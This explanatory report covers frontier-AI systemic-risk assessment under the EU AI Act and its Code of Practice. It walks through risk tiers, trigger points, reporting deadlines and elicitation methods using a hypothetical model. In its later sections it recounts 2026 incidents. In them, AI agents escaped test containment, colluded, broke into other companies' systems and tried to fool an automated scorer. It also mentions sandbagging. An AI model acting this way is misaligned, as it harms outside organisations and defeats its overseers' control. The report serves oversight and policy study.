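# Systemic risk assessment of frontier AI models: evaluations, red-teaming, safety margins and independent evaluators

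## What systemic risk is and what the rules require

Systemic risk assessment is how a developer finds out whether a very capable AI model could cause large-scale harm, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release it. The developer tests the model, studies how people might misuse it and how it might misbehave, compares the findings with limits set beforehand, and adds safeguards where the model exceeds them. The EU's 2024 AI Act makes this a legal duty. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) describes most fully how to carry it out. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

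### The legal definitions

These duties apply to the model, whatever product someone later builds on it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. One such model might run a chatbot, a coding assistant and a search tool for doctors. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses training compute as a rough indicator. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose,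 or be general-purpose without meeting them.

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models have been shown to do. This standard is relative, so a model at the frontier in 2023 can no longer meet it by 2026 if other models have overtaken it.

Risk, in the Act, means the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a risk to be *systemic* under Article 3(65), three things have to be true of it:

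- It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either through the reach of the models or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the companies that build on it and on to their users.

The specificity requirement excludes most of the risks that fall outside the Act's definition. For example, a frontier model can write a convincing defamatory letter, but a much weaker model can too, so the letter is not a systemic risk under the Act, however much it hurts its victim.

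Unlike ordinary product risk, systemic risk can arise without a malfunction. An ordinary product has a known use and a known way of failing. The Act's definition of a "safety component", for example, covers parts whose failure endangers people or property, such as a brake controller. A model that finds software flaws as its developer intended is still dangerous when a criminal uses it, and the people harmed may never have used the model.

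The Act also has a separate category, the "high-risk AI system", which is easy to confuse with a model that carries systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), a system is high-risk because of its intended use, for instance in education, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, whereas a model is judged by its capability, level of advancement and potential impact. The article compares the system to a supersonic aircraft and the model to a jet engine that could go into many craft, civilian or military. A developer that builds its own model into its own system and sells that system must meet the duties for both, according to a recital in the copy of the Act on a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

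### Which models fall under the rules

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

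Heron, a hypothetical model that writes and repairs software, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The notification may include arguments that Heron, despite its compute, does not match the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties stop applying from the moment it informs the developer; if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment Heron crossed the threshold. An open-source licence makes no difference, since the exemptions for open models exclude those with systemic risk. Another company that fine-tunes Heron becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, in this case more than 10^25 FLOP, which very few companies would.

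### The four duties and the Code

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full. They must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks;
3. track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
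4. keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The law itself gives little guidance beyond that. It does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk a developer may accept, and the Code exists to supply the method.

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* over nine months. Nine chairs and vice-chairs were responsible for the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups, which drew on comments from providers, civil society and other experts through several drafts. The final text came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

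Signing the Code gives a provider a lighter administrative burden and a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that the provider has broken the law. Under Article 55(2), only European harmonised standards grant a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence as compliance. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, and the Code's own objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstated the protection when it described the incentive to sign as a presumption of conformity.

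In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Code, records that Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from Article 55, since a non-signatory has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same four duties. Many signatories are small firms for which only the chapters on transparency and copyright are likely to matter, so a signature does not imply that a company makes a frontier model.

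### What the assessment examines

Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four risks, which the Code calls "specified". The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* describes them as follows.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons easier for novices to obtain or more destructive in expert hands |
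| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers |

The Code traces these risks to three kinds of source, and much of any assessment depends on distinguishing them. A *capability* is something the model can do. Heron can find an unknown flaw in a web server and write code that exploits it. A *propensity* is an inclination to behave in some way. When a task stalls, Heron might tend to break into a neighbouring machine without being told to. An *affordance* is a feature of the model's configuration or surroundings that allows it to act, such as a live internet connection.

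If the developer connects Heron to the internet, the risk rises sharply, even though the model's skill at writing exploits and its tendency to stray stay the same. A capability test score would not reflect the change. Even a model with excellent propensities is a hazard if a thief can copy its parameters and train the good behaviour away.

### The full assessment, step by step

A developer carries out the Code's full cycle at least before putting a model on the market, and again when certain changes undermine the earlier finding. The developer works from a *Framework*, a standing document that describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. The following example takes Heron through the cycle, and all figures are invented.

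To **identify** systemic risks, the developer automatically lists the four specified ones. It then compiles other candidates from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole) and checks whether each meets the legal definition. It also considers features that make a risk worse, such as speed, irreversibility, or the power of a few people to do disproportionate damage. Heron's developer considers discrimination in hiring but leaves it off the list after concluding that older models produce the same bias.

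For each remaining risk, the developer writes **scenarios** describing how it could come about. The Code leaves their number and detail to the developer's judgement. In one of Heron's scenarios, a criminal group with modest skills uses the model to find a flaw in hospital-records software, writes an exploit, and shuts down a hospital network for ransom.

**Analyse.** Here the developer gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident databases and expert interviews; evaluates the model itself, including by open-ended testing for behaviour nobody expected; models the pathway from the scenario to the harm; and estimates probability and severity. Monitoring after release feeds the same analysis. Suppose that ten such groups try each year. Each has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit without Heron and a 20% chance with it, one working exploit in ten causes a shutdown,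 and a shutdown costs €100 million. The expected harm that Heron adds is then

10 × (0.20 − 0.05) × 0.10 × €100 million = €15 million a year.

Tests of Heron mainly inform one number in that calculation, the 20%. The number of groups, the share of exploits that succeed and the cost of a shutdown come from incident records and expert judgement, and an error in any of them directly affects the result. The Code does not prescribe this or any other formula. A developer may express its estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix of likelihood against damage, or a single word such as "moderate".

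The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing what it has found with the acceptance criteria in its Framework, leaving a safety margin for error and later change. These criteria are normally measurable levels of capability, called risk tiers. The developer must judge each risk separately and then the overall risk. Heron has reached a tier for which the Framework requires restricted access and a filter on exploit requests. It has neither, so its cyber risk is not acceptable and the release cannot go ahead. The developer set that tier itself, as every signatory does. According to the reviews of industry practice that CSET cited in 2025, almost no developer had yet defined an acceptable level of risk.

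**Mitigate and reassess.** The developer limits Heron to vetted security firms and installs the filter. It then returns to the identification step, though it need not repeat work that is still valid. If only one group a year now gets past the controls, the same calculation gives €1.5 million instead of €15 million. That reduction depends entirely on how well the filter and the vetting work, so the second round has to test the safeguards as well as the model.

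**Report.** Finally, the developer sends a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. The report sets out the detailed case that Heron's risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail, and how the risk compares with and without safeguards. It also includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Signatories publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit because it keeps outsiders from judging the developers' practice.

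The developer makes every judgement in this sequence, apart from whatever outside evaluators contribute. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that three civil-society groups and several researchers complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

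### Disputes over scope

Heron's developer dropped discrimination from its list in a single step that is open to challenge. The Act's definition of systemic risk and the Code's list of risk types both include fundamental rights alongside public health and security. Yet none of the four specified risks is a rights harm in itself. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since its description mentions damage to fundamental rights and exploitation based on protected characteristics. Discrimination, loss of privacy and non-consensual intimate images appear only as examples for a developer to draw on when it compiles its own list, and it can then find that one of them is not systemic. Even if it keeps the risk, it may use criteria other than measurable tiers where tiers are unsuitable, which it may not do for the four specified risks.

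The difference is legally defensible. Biased hiring tools and fake nude images do not need a frontier model, so they do not easily meet the specificity test. Rights harms also depend heavily on how a system is used, and the Act addresses some of them at that stage by requiring certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment from 2 December 2027. But this reasoning does not cover every rights harm. Reading a whole population's private messages and inferring each person's politics becomes more feasible as models improve, and the Code lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the sources of systemic risk. For such harms, leaving the choice to the developer looks too lenient.

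There is also a dispute over how many companies the rules should cover. In a statement published with the Code, its chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They warned that the compute threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. The legal definition of systemic risk shifts as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold for presuming that a model meets it is fixed. CSET's examples of systemic-risk models included GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and is now far behind the best systems.

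The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures based on capability, or at least give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and under a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In late August the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many have a model in the systemic-risk class. If most of them do, the rules already reach more companies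 than the drafters had in mind when they decided how demanding to make the Code.

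## When an assessment must be done: trigger points, release and material changes

Heron's developer went through the full cycle shortly before release, but a model rarely stays as it was when tested. Its skills grow during training, customers connect it to new tools after launch, and researchers find better ways to measure what it can do. The Code therefore sets three occasions for assessment: trigger points, release and material changes. They differ in what prompts them and how thorough the assessment must be.

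### The three occasions

A *trigger point* is a moment fixed in advance at which the developer runs a lighter evaluation. In Measure 1.2 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues suggest defining trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering) or affordances. For example, Heron's developer might run automated cyber tests when training passes 10^25 FLOP and again before the model first gets internet access. The developer must describe and justify these points in its Framework, but it chooses their number and spacing. The tests serve as an early warning and need not meet the Code's standards for rigour, outside involvement or elicitation (bringing out a model's full ability). If the results are worrying, the developer must widen the assessment or run the full cycle.

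Early company policies used a simpler rule based on *effective compute*, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for an evaluation at every fourfold increase, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 at every sixfold increase. The multiple also served as a margin for error between tests. Drafts of the Code kept the idea as "milestones", but the final text replaced them with trigger points, which can be based on compute or on other factors. That was probably the right choice, since a model can become more dangerous after training, when someone gives it a tool or more time to think. The drawback is that each company now picks its own trigger points, whereas outsiders could state the old rule in one number.

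The *full assessment* is the complete cycle that Heron went through, due before a model goes on the EU market.

A *material change* is anything that seriously weakens the developer's case that the risks are acceptable. The developer must then repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report. Measure 7.6 gives five examples:

- One of the conditions comes true that the developer had listed in the Model Report as defeating its case.
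- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People start to use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs that involves the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

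A material change can therefore occur while the model stays the same. If a researcher shows in March that the cyber tests from January missed half of what Heron can do, the January finding is no longer valid. An incident with a "similar model" also counts, so a company may have to reassess its own model after an incident at a competitor.

### Deadlines for the Model Report

The developer must send the Model Report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The Code does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before release.

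Under Measure 7.7, a developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must then send an interim report without delay, explaining why it finds the risks acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that justification, how it decided to proceed, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include evaluation results, samples of the model's output or reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion without the evidence for up to three weeks while customers already use the model. The assessment itself must still be complete before release.

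The rule for updates is stricter when the developer causes the change. If it deliberately alters the model, it must complete a new full assessment and an updated report before releasing the altered version. After an incident or a new research finding, it must finish both within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning about it. That difference is fair, because a company can't choose when an accident happens. Still, the model can stay on sale while the developer works out whether the original case for it still holds. Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary only if it finds the risk unacceptable or foresees that it soon will be. The developer must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of confirming it, although the 15-day delay is available here too.

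There is also a regular deadline. For any model among its most capable on the market, a developer must send an updated report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. It can skip this update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
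- For every identified risk, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed.

The second exception depends on a planned launch, which may be delayed. The Code has no rule for a developer that skips the update and then postpones the launch, though on a plain reading the duty to update applies again.

### One model's calendar

The following calendar covers Heron from training to its first update. The dates are invented, and the business-day counts don't account for public holidays. Heron is its developer's first model in this class, so the developer also has to adopt a Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

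| Date | What the developer does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Approves a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and so learns that Heron will cross the threshold | Two weeks to notify the Commission |
| 15 January | Notifies the Commission | Three days before the deadline |
| 12 February | Confirms its Framework | Last day of the four weeks |
| 15 March | Runs automated cyber tests as training passes 10^25 FLOP | Trigger point (compute) |
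| 10 May | Tests again before Heron first gets tools | Trigger point (affordances) |
| 1 June to 1 July | Carries out the full assessment and finds the risk acceptable with vetting and a filter | Required before release |
| 12 July | Releases Heron and sends an interim report | Interim report due without delay |
| 2 August | Sends the full Model Report | Last of the 15 business days |
| 4 October | Plans to give Heron live internet access and starts a second full assessment | Material change (affordances) |
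| 29 October | Completes the assessment and confirms the updated report | Required before the change goes out |
| 1 November | Switches on internet access | |
| 5 November | Gives the AI Office the updated report | Last of the five business days |

If the six months run from the latest report, the next update is due by 5 May 2028. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so each full assessment takes about a month. Heron spends almost five months in training before anyone has to test it to the Code's full standard. Until June, any warning depends on the trigger points Heron's developer chose and on whatever other monitoring the developer runs.

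### Hard cases

Suppose Heron's developer retrains the model every month and ships each new checkpoint (a saved state of the model's parameters) under the old name. The name is irrelevant because one model can have many versions under the Code's glossary, and the assessment covers all those that together make up its risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards. The developer can't know whether a new checkpoint's capabilities or propensities differ materially from those it assessed without testing it, so a sensible Framework would treat every checkpoint meant for release as a trigger point.

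A new tool is usually easier to judge. Adding a calculator hardly affects Heron's cyber risk, but adding a live internet connection does. Judging the change is harder when a customer adds the tool. If a hospital supplier connects Heron to its clients' networks, it changes how people use the model, which can justify an update. But Heron's developer did not release the change, so the looser deadline seems to apply.

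More inference compute is the easiest change to overlook, because the parameters stay the same and the developer may only raise a usage limit. It can affect behaviour as well as skill. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI investigated a break-in by its own agents, models that act on their own through tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some agents pursued riskier strategies, further outside their task, as they used more reasoning effort. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the reasoning budgets were far larger than any in the company's public products. Whether a higher limit is a material change depends on the budget at which the developer first tested. If it tested Heron with ten hours of reasoning per task, the finding still holds when the customer limit rises from one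 hour to five, but if it tested only up to one hour, Heron's behaviour at five is unknown.

The rules are weakest for a model that never leaves the company. If Heron's developer trains a stronger model, Egret, only to help its own staff write code, and never puts it on the market, the date that would force a full assessment never comes. Measure 4.2 of the Code still applies. It lets a developer proceed with developing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and the glossary counts the developer's own use. This requires some assessment but sets no date for it. Recital 97 of the AI Act loosens the duty further by exempting a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. Whether Egret qualifies is arguable, since it helps write software that the company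 sells.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a developer that releases a slight variation on a tested model can skip some of the work by comparing the new model, one risk at a time, with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have gone on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

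The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" for that risk under three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
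3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for missing information and measurement error. In return, it does not need independent external evaluators for that risk, either before release or during later monitoring. A model that qualifies for every identified risk also needs no six-monthly updates. It still needs a Model Report, in which the developer must justify the comparison.

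Small increases in risk could add up under this exemption. As Appendix 2 is worded, a similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one once its own assessment is complete and the AI Office has its report. In the earlier estimate, Heron without safeguards added €15 million a year in expected harm. Each extra percentage point on a criminal group's chance of producing a working exploit adds €1 million a year (10 × 0.01 × 0.10 × €100 million). If every monthly version adds one point, no single version increases the total by more than 7%, which a developer might well call minor. After eight versions, expected harm has risen by more than half, to €23 million a year, and no outside evaluator has had to test any of them.

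A developer acting in good faith should see, from all eight results together, reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased, and the Code's recitals call for reading every measure in light of its purpose. But the exemption only requires comparing two models, so nobody has to look at the whole series. Benchmarks may not help much either, because a test can show little improvement if the reference model already scores 98% on it. Comparing each version with the last one that outside evaluators tested would solve most of this problem.

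If new evidence later shows that the reference model's risks were not acceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out everything it skipped. That is a long time for a model that was exempt from outside testing because of a comparison that turned out to be wrong.

### Is assessment before release early enough?

Release is the only fixed date for the first full assessment. The argument for choosing that date has three premises:

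1. A model causes large-scale harm through people outside the company, so the danger starts at release.
2. Until then, the company can contain the model.
3. Tests of the finished model, just before release, reveal the capabilities and propensities that matter.

If all three premises hold, a full assessment before release comes early enough. Waiting until then also has practical advantages, because a half-trained model's scores are weak evidence about the finished model, and monthly full assessments would take up evaluators' time on versions the developer is about to discard. But several incidents in 2026 count against each premise.

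In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype.

The behaviour began well before that evaluation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, dates the earliest relevant activity to a training run on 8 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected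 service offline after it failed on 4 July and resumed evaluations a few days later. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July.

OpenAI then invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR's investigators concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. These counts are approximate. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July,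 and its data missed a small fraction of the activity. There was so much text that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The behaviour arose in training, and the break-in happened during a capability evaluation. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model, so the Code's timetable would never have required a full assessment of it. No outside user took part, which contradicts the premise that danger starts at release. The damage to Hugging Face was serious. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This was not large-scale harm in the Act's sense, at least on the published accounts, but Hugging Face supplies models and data to many other companies, and a worse intrusion could have spread through them.

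Anthropic's incidents were smaller and went unnoticed for longer. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Three incidents in that many runs may understate the models' rate of misbehaviour, because a model could only reach real systems in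 runs that had an open route to them, and most may have had none.

These cases also show that containment can fail in more than one way. OpenAI's agents broke through it, while Anthropic's models had internet access because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts. The institute reported this on 4 August and found that the model had not escaped the test environment or caused real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, Axios reported.

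The tests added to the danger because evaluators switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse, so that they can measure its full ability. Under the Code, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all running models in that state. A capability evaluation can therefore be the most dangerous point before a model's release, and it needs its own check beforehand, covering containment and what the model tends to do when it gets stuck on a task.

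Testing before release also did not reliably reveal the problem. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A company that tested only the public configuration could therefore have found little wrong with a model that was dangerous when used inside the company.

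Earlier checks might have worked better. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that attempts to probe the infrastructure and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more frequent as training went on. Tests at intervals during that run could have picked up the trend. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they did not do when they received one on 27 June.

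The Code uses trigger points for this stage but sets its lowest standard of testing there. That looks like a mistake for models that can attack computer systems. A thorough assessment of propensities and containment should come before such a model first gets tools in training, and again before anyone tests it without safeguards. These assessments need not include everything required for a release.

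### The pauses that followed

Both companies stopped part of their work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also kept many training and evaluation workloads for its next model, Astra, on hold until they met stricter security requirements. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

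Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It restarted its own tests of unreleased models fairly soon but kept outside tests on hold longer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company lifted the pause on outside evaluations, with new rules for third-party testers.

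Measure 4.2 requires pausing development until the risks are acceptable, whether or not a release is near. Pausing evaluations removes an immediate danger, but it also stops the tests that a full assessment needs, so under the Code a developer that cannot test a model safely cannot release it either. A company with a launch date then has a strong incentive to restart testing before it has fixed the containment.

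## Capability evaluations: what they measure and how

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when the tester makes it perform as well as possible. The cyber tests that Anthropic suspended in July were of this kind. In the assessment of Heron, similar tests were the basis for the 20% estimate of the chance that a criminal group with modest skills produces a working exploit with the model's help. No test measures that chance directly, so an evaluator scores something simpler, such as whether Heron can break into a practice server, and infers the chance from the result.

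### Capability, benchmark scores and propensity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes models easy to compare. A benchmark score is evidence about a systemic risk only if the tasks resemble a step in one of the developer's scenarios and the tester has made a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance. For example, a high score on a general coding benchmark is weak evidence that Heron could shut down a hospital network.

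A propensity test can use the same practice server with a different set-up. To test capability, the evaluator switches off Heron's refusals and orders it to break in. To test propensity, the evaluator gives Heron an ordinary repair job that can't succeed, leaves a neighbouring machine unlocked, and sees whether Heron breaks in unasked. Refusing to attack is a good result in the propensity test, but in the capability test it hides what Heron can do.

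Propensities can also shift with the wording of a request. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) reworded 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, placed them in simulated work settings and ran them on 18 models. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers scored each item by its worst response instead of the average.

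Their dashboard also lets users blend safety with capability:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score (higher is safer), c is a capability score out of 100, and w is a weight that the user picks. A model with s = 80 and c = 50 scores 80 when w is 0, 63 when w is 0.5 and 50 when w is 1. Test results can't determine the right weight, so a single "risk" grade partly reflects the user's view of how much capability matters. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, recommends using both kinds of evidence. He argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk and that a model below the frontier can still behave dangerously.

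In a capability evaluation, the tester fixes the tasks and scoring in advance, which allows comparison across models but misses failures the tester didn't anticipate. Red-teamers look for those failures and change their approach as they go.

### From question sets to human trials

Measure 3.2 of the Code lists many acceptable methods without ranking them. The table below orders four of them by how close they come to real harm.

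| Method | What the evaluator scores | What the developer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The share of correct answers | The model has knowledge that an attacker needs |
| Automated task | Whether the model reaches a result that a program can check | The model can carry out one step of an attack |
| Simulated environment | How much of a long operation the model completes | The model could carry out a whole operation in a similar setting |
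| Uplift study | How often people succeed with the model and without it | How much the model would improve a real attacker's chances |

Question sets are cheap and quick to run, and in biology frontier models already outperform experts on several of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of these questions, in technical language. Novices may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, so a high score can overstate how much the model would help them.

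Many automated tasks in cybersecurity are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. Simulated environments test whether a model can link such steps. Uplift studies test how much a model helps people, although they use volunteers instead of attackers and a harmless task instead of building a weapon.

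The quick methods are most informative when the model fails. If Heron can't find a simple flaw in an isolated exercise, even with all the help the tester can give, it is very unlikely to take over a network on its own. Passing the exercise establishes much less, because many obstacles remain between one exploit and a hospital shutdown. As frontier models pass more of the quick tests, developers lose the easiest way to rule out a risk and must use slower ones.

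### Elicitation

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. The Code defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model's performance systematically, so that the test measures the full range of what people could likely get from it. For Heron's cyber tests, the work might go as follows:

1. **Version.** The tester starts, ideally, with a *helpful-only* version, from which the developer has removed or reduced refusals.
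2. **Tools.** Heron gets what an attacker would have, such as a command line, a code editor and standard hacking software.
3. **Scaffolding.** The tester writes a program around the model that passes it the results of its actions, keeps notes for it during long tasks and lets it try again after an error.
4. **Compute.** The tester decides how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) Heron may use per attempt, and how many attempts it gets.
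5. **Prompts and fine-tuning.** The tester rewrites the instructions and, if that isn't enough, trains Heron further on examples of similar tasks.
6. **Inspection.** The tester reads the failed runs, looks for software bugs, leftover refusals and signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and repeats the test after fixing what went wrong.

Tuning scaffolds on the test tasks would inflate the score, so METR tries them out on a small set of development tasks and then runs the model on a separate, larger set.

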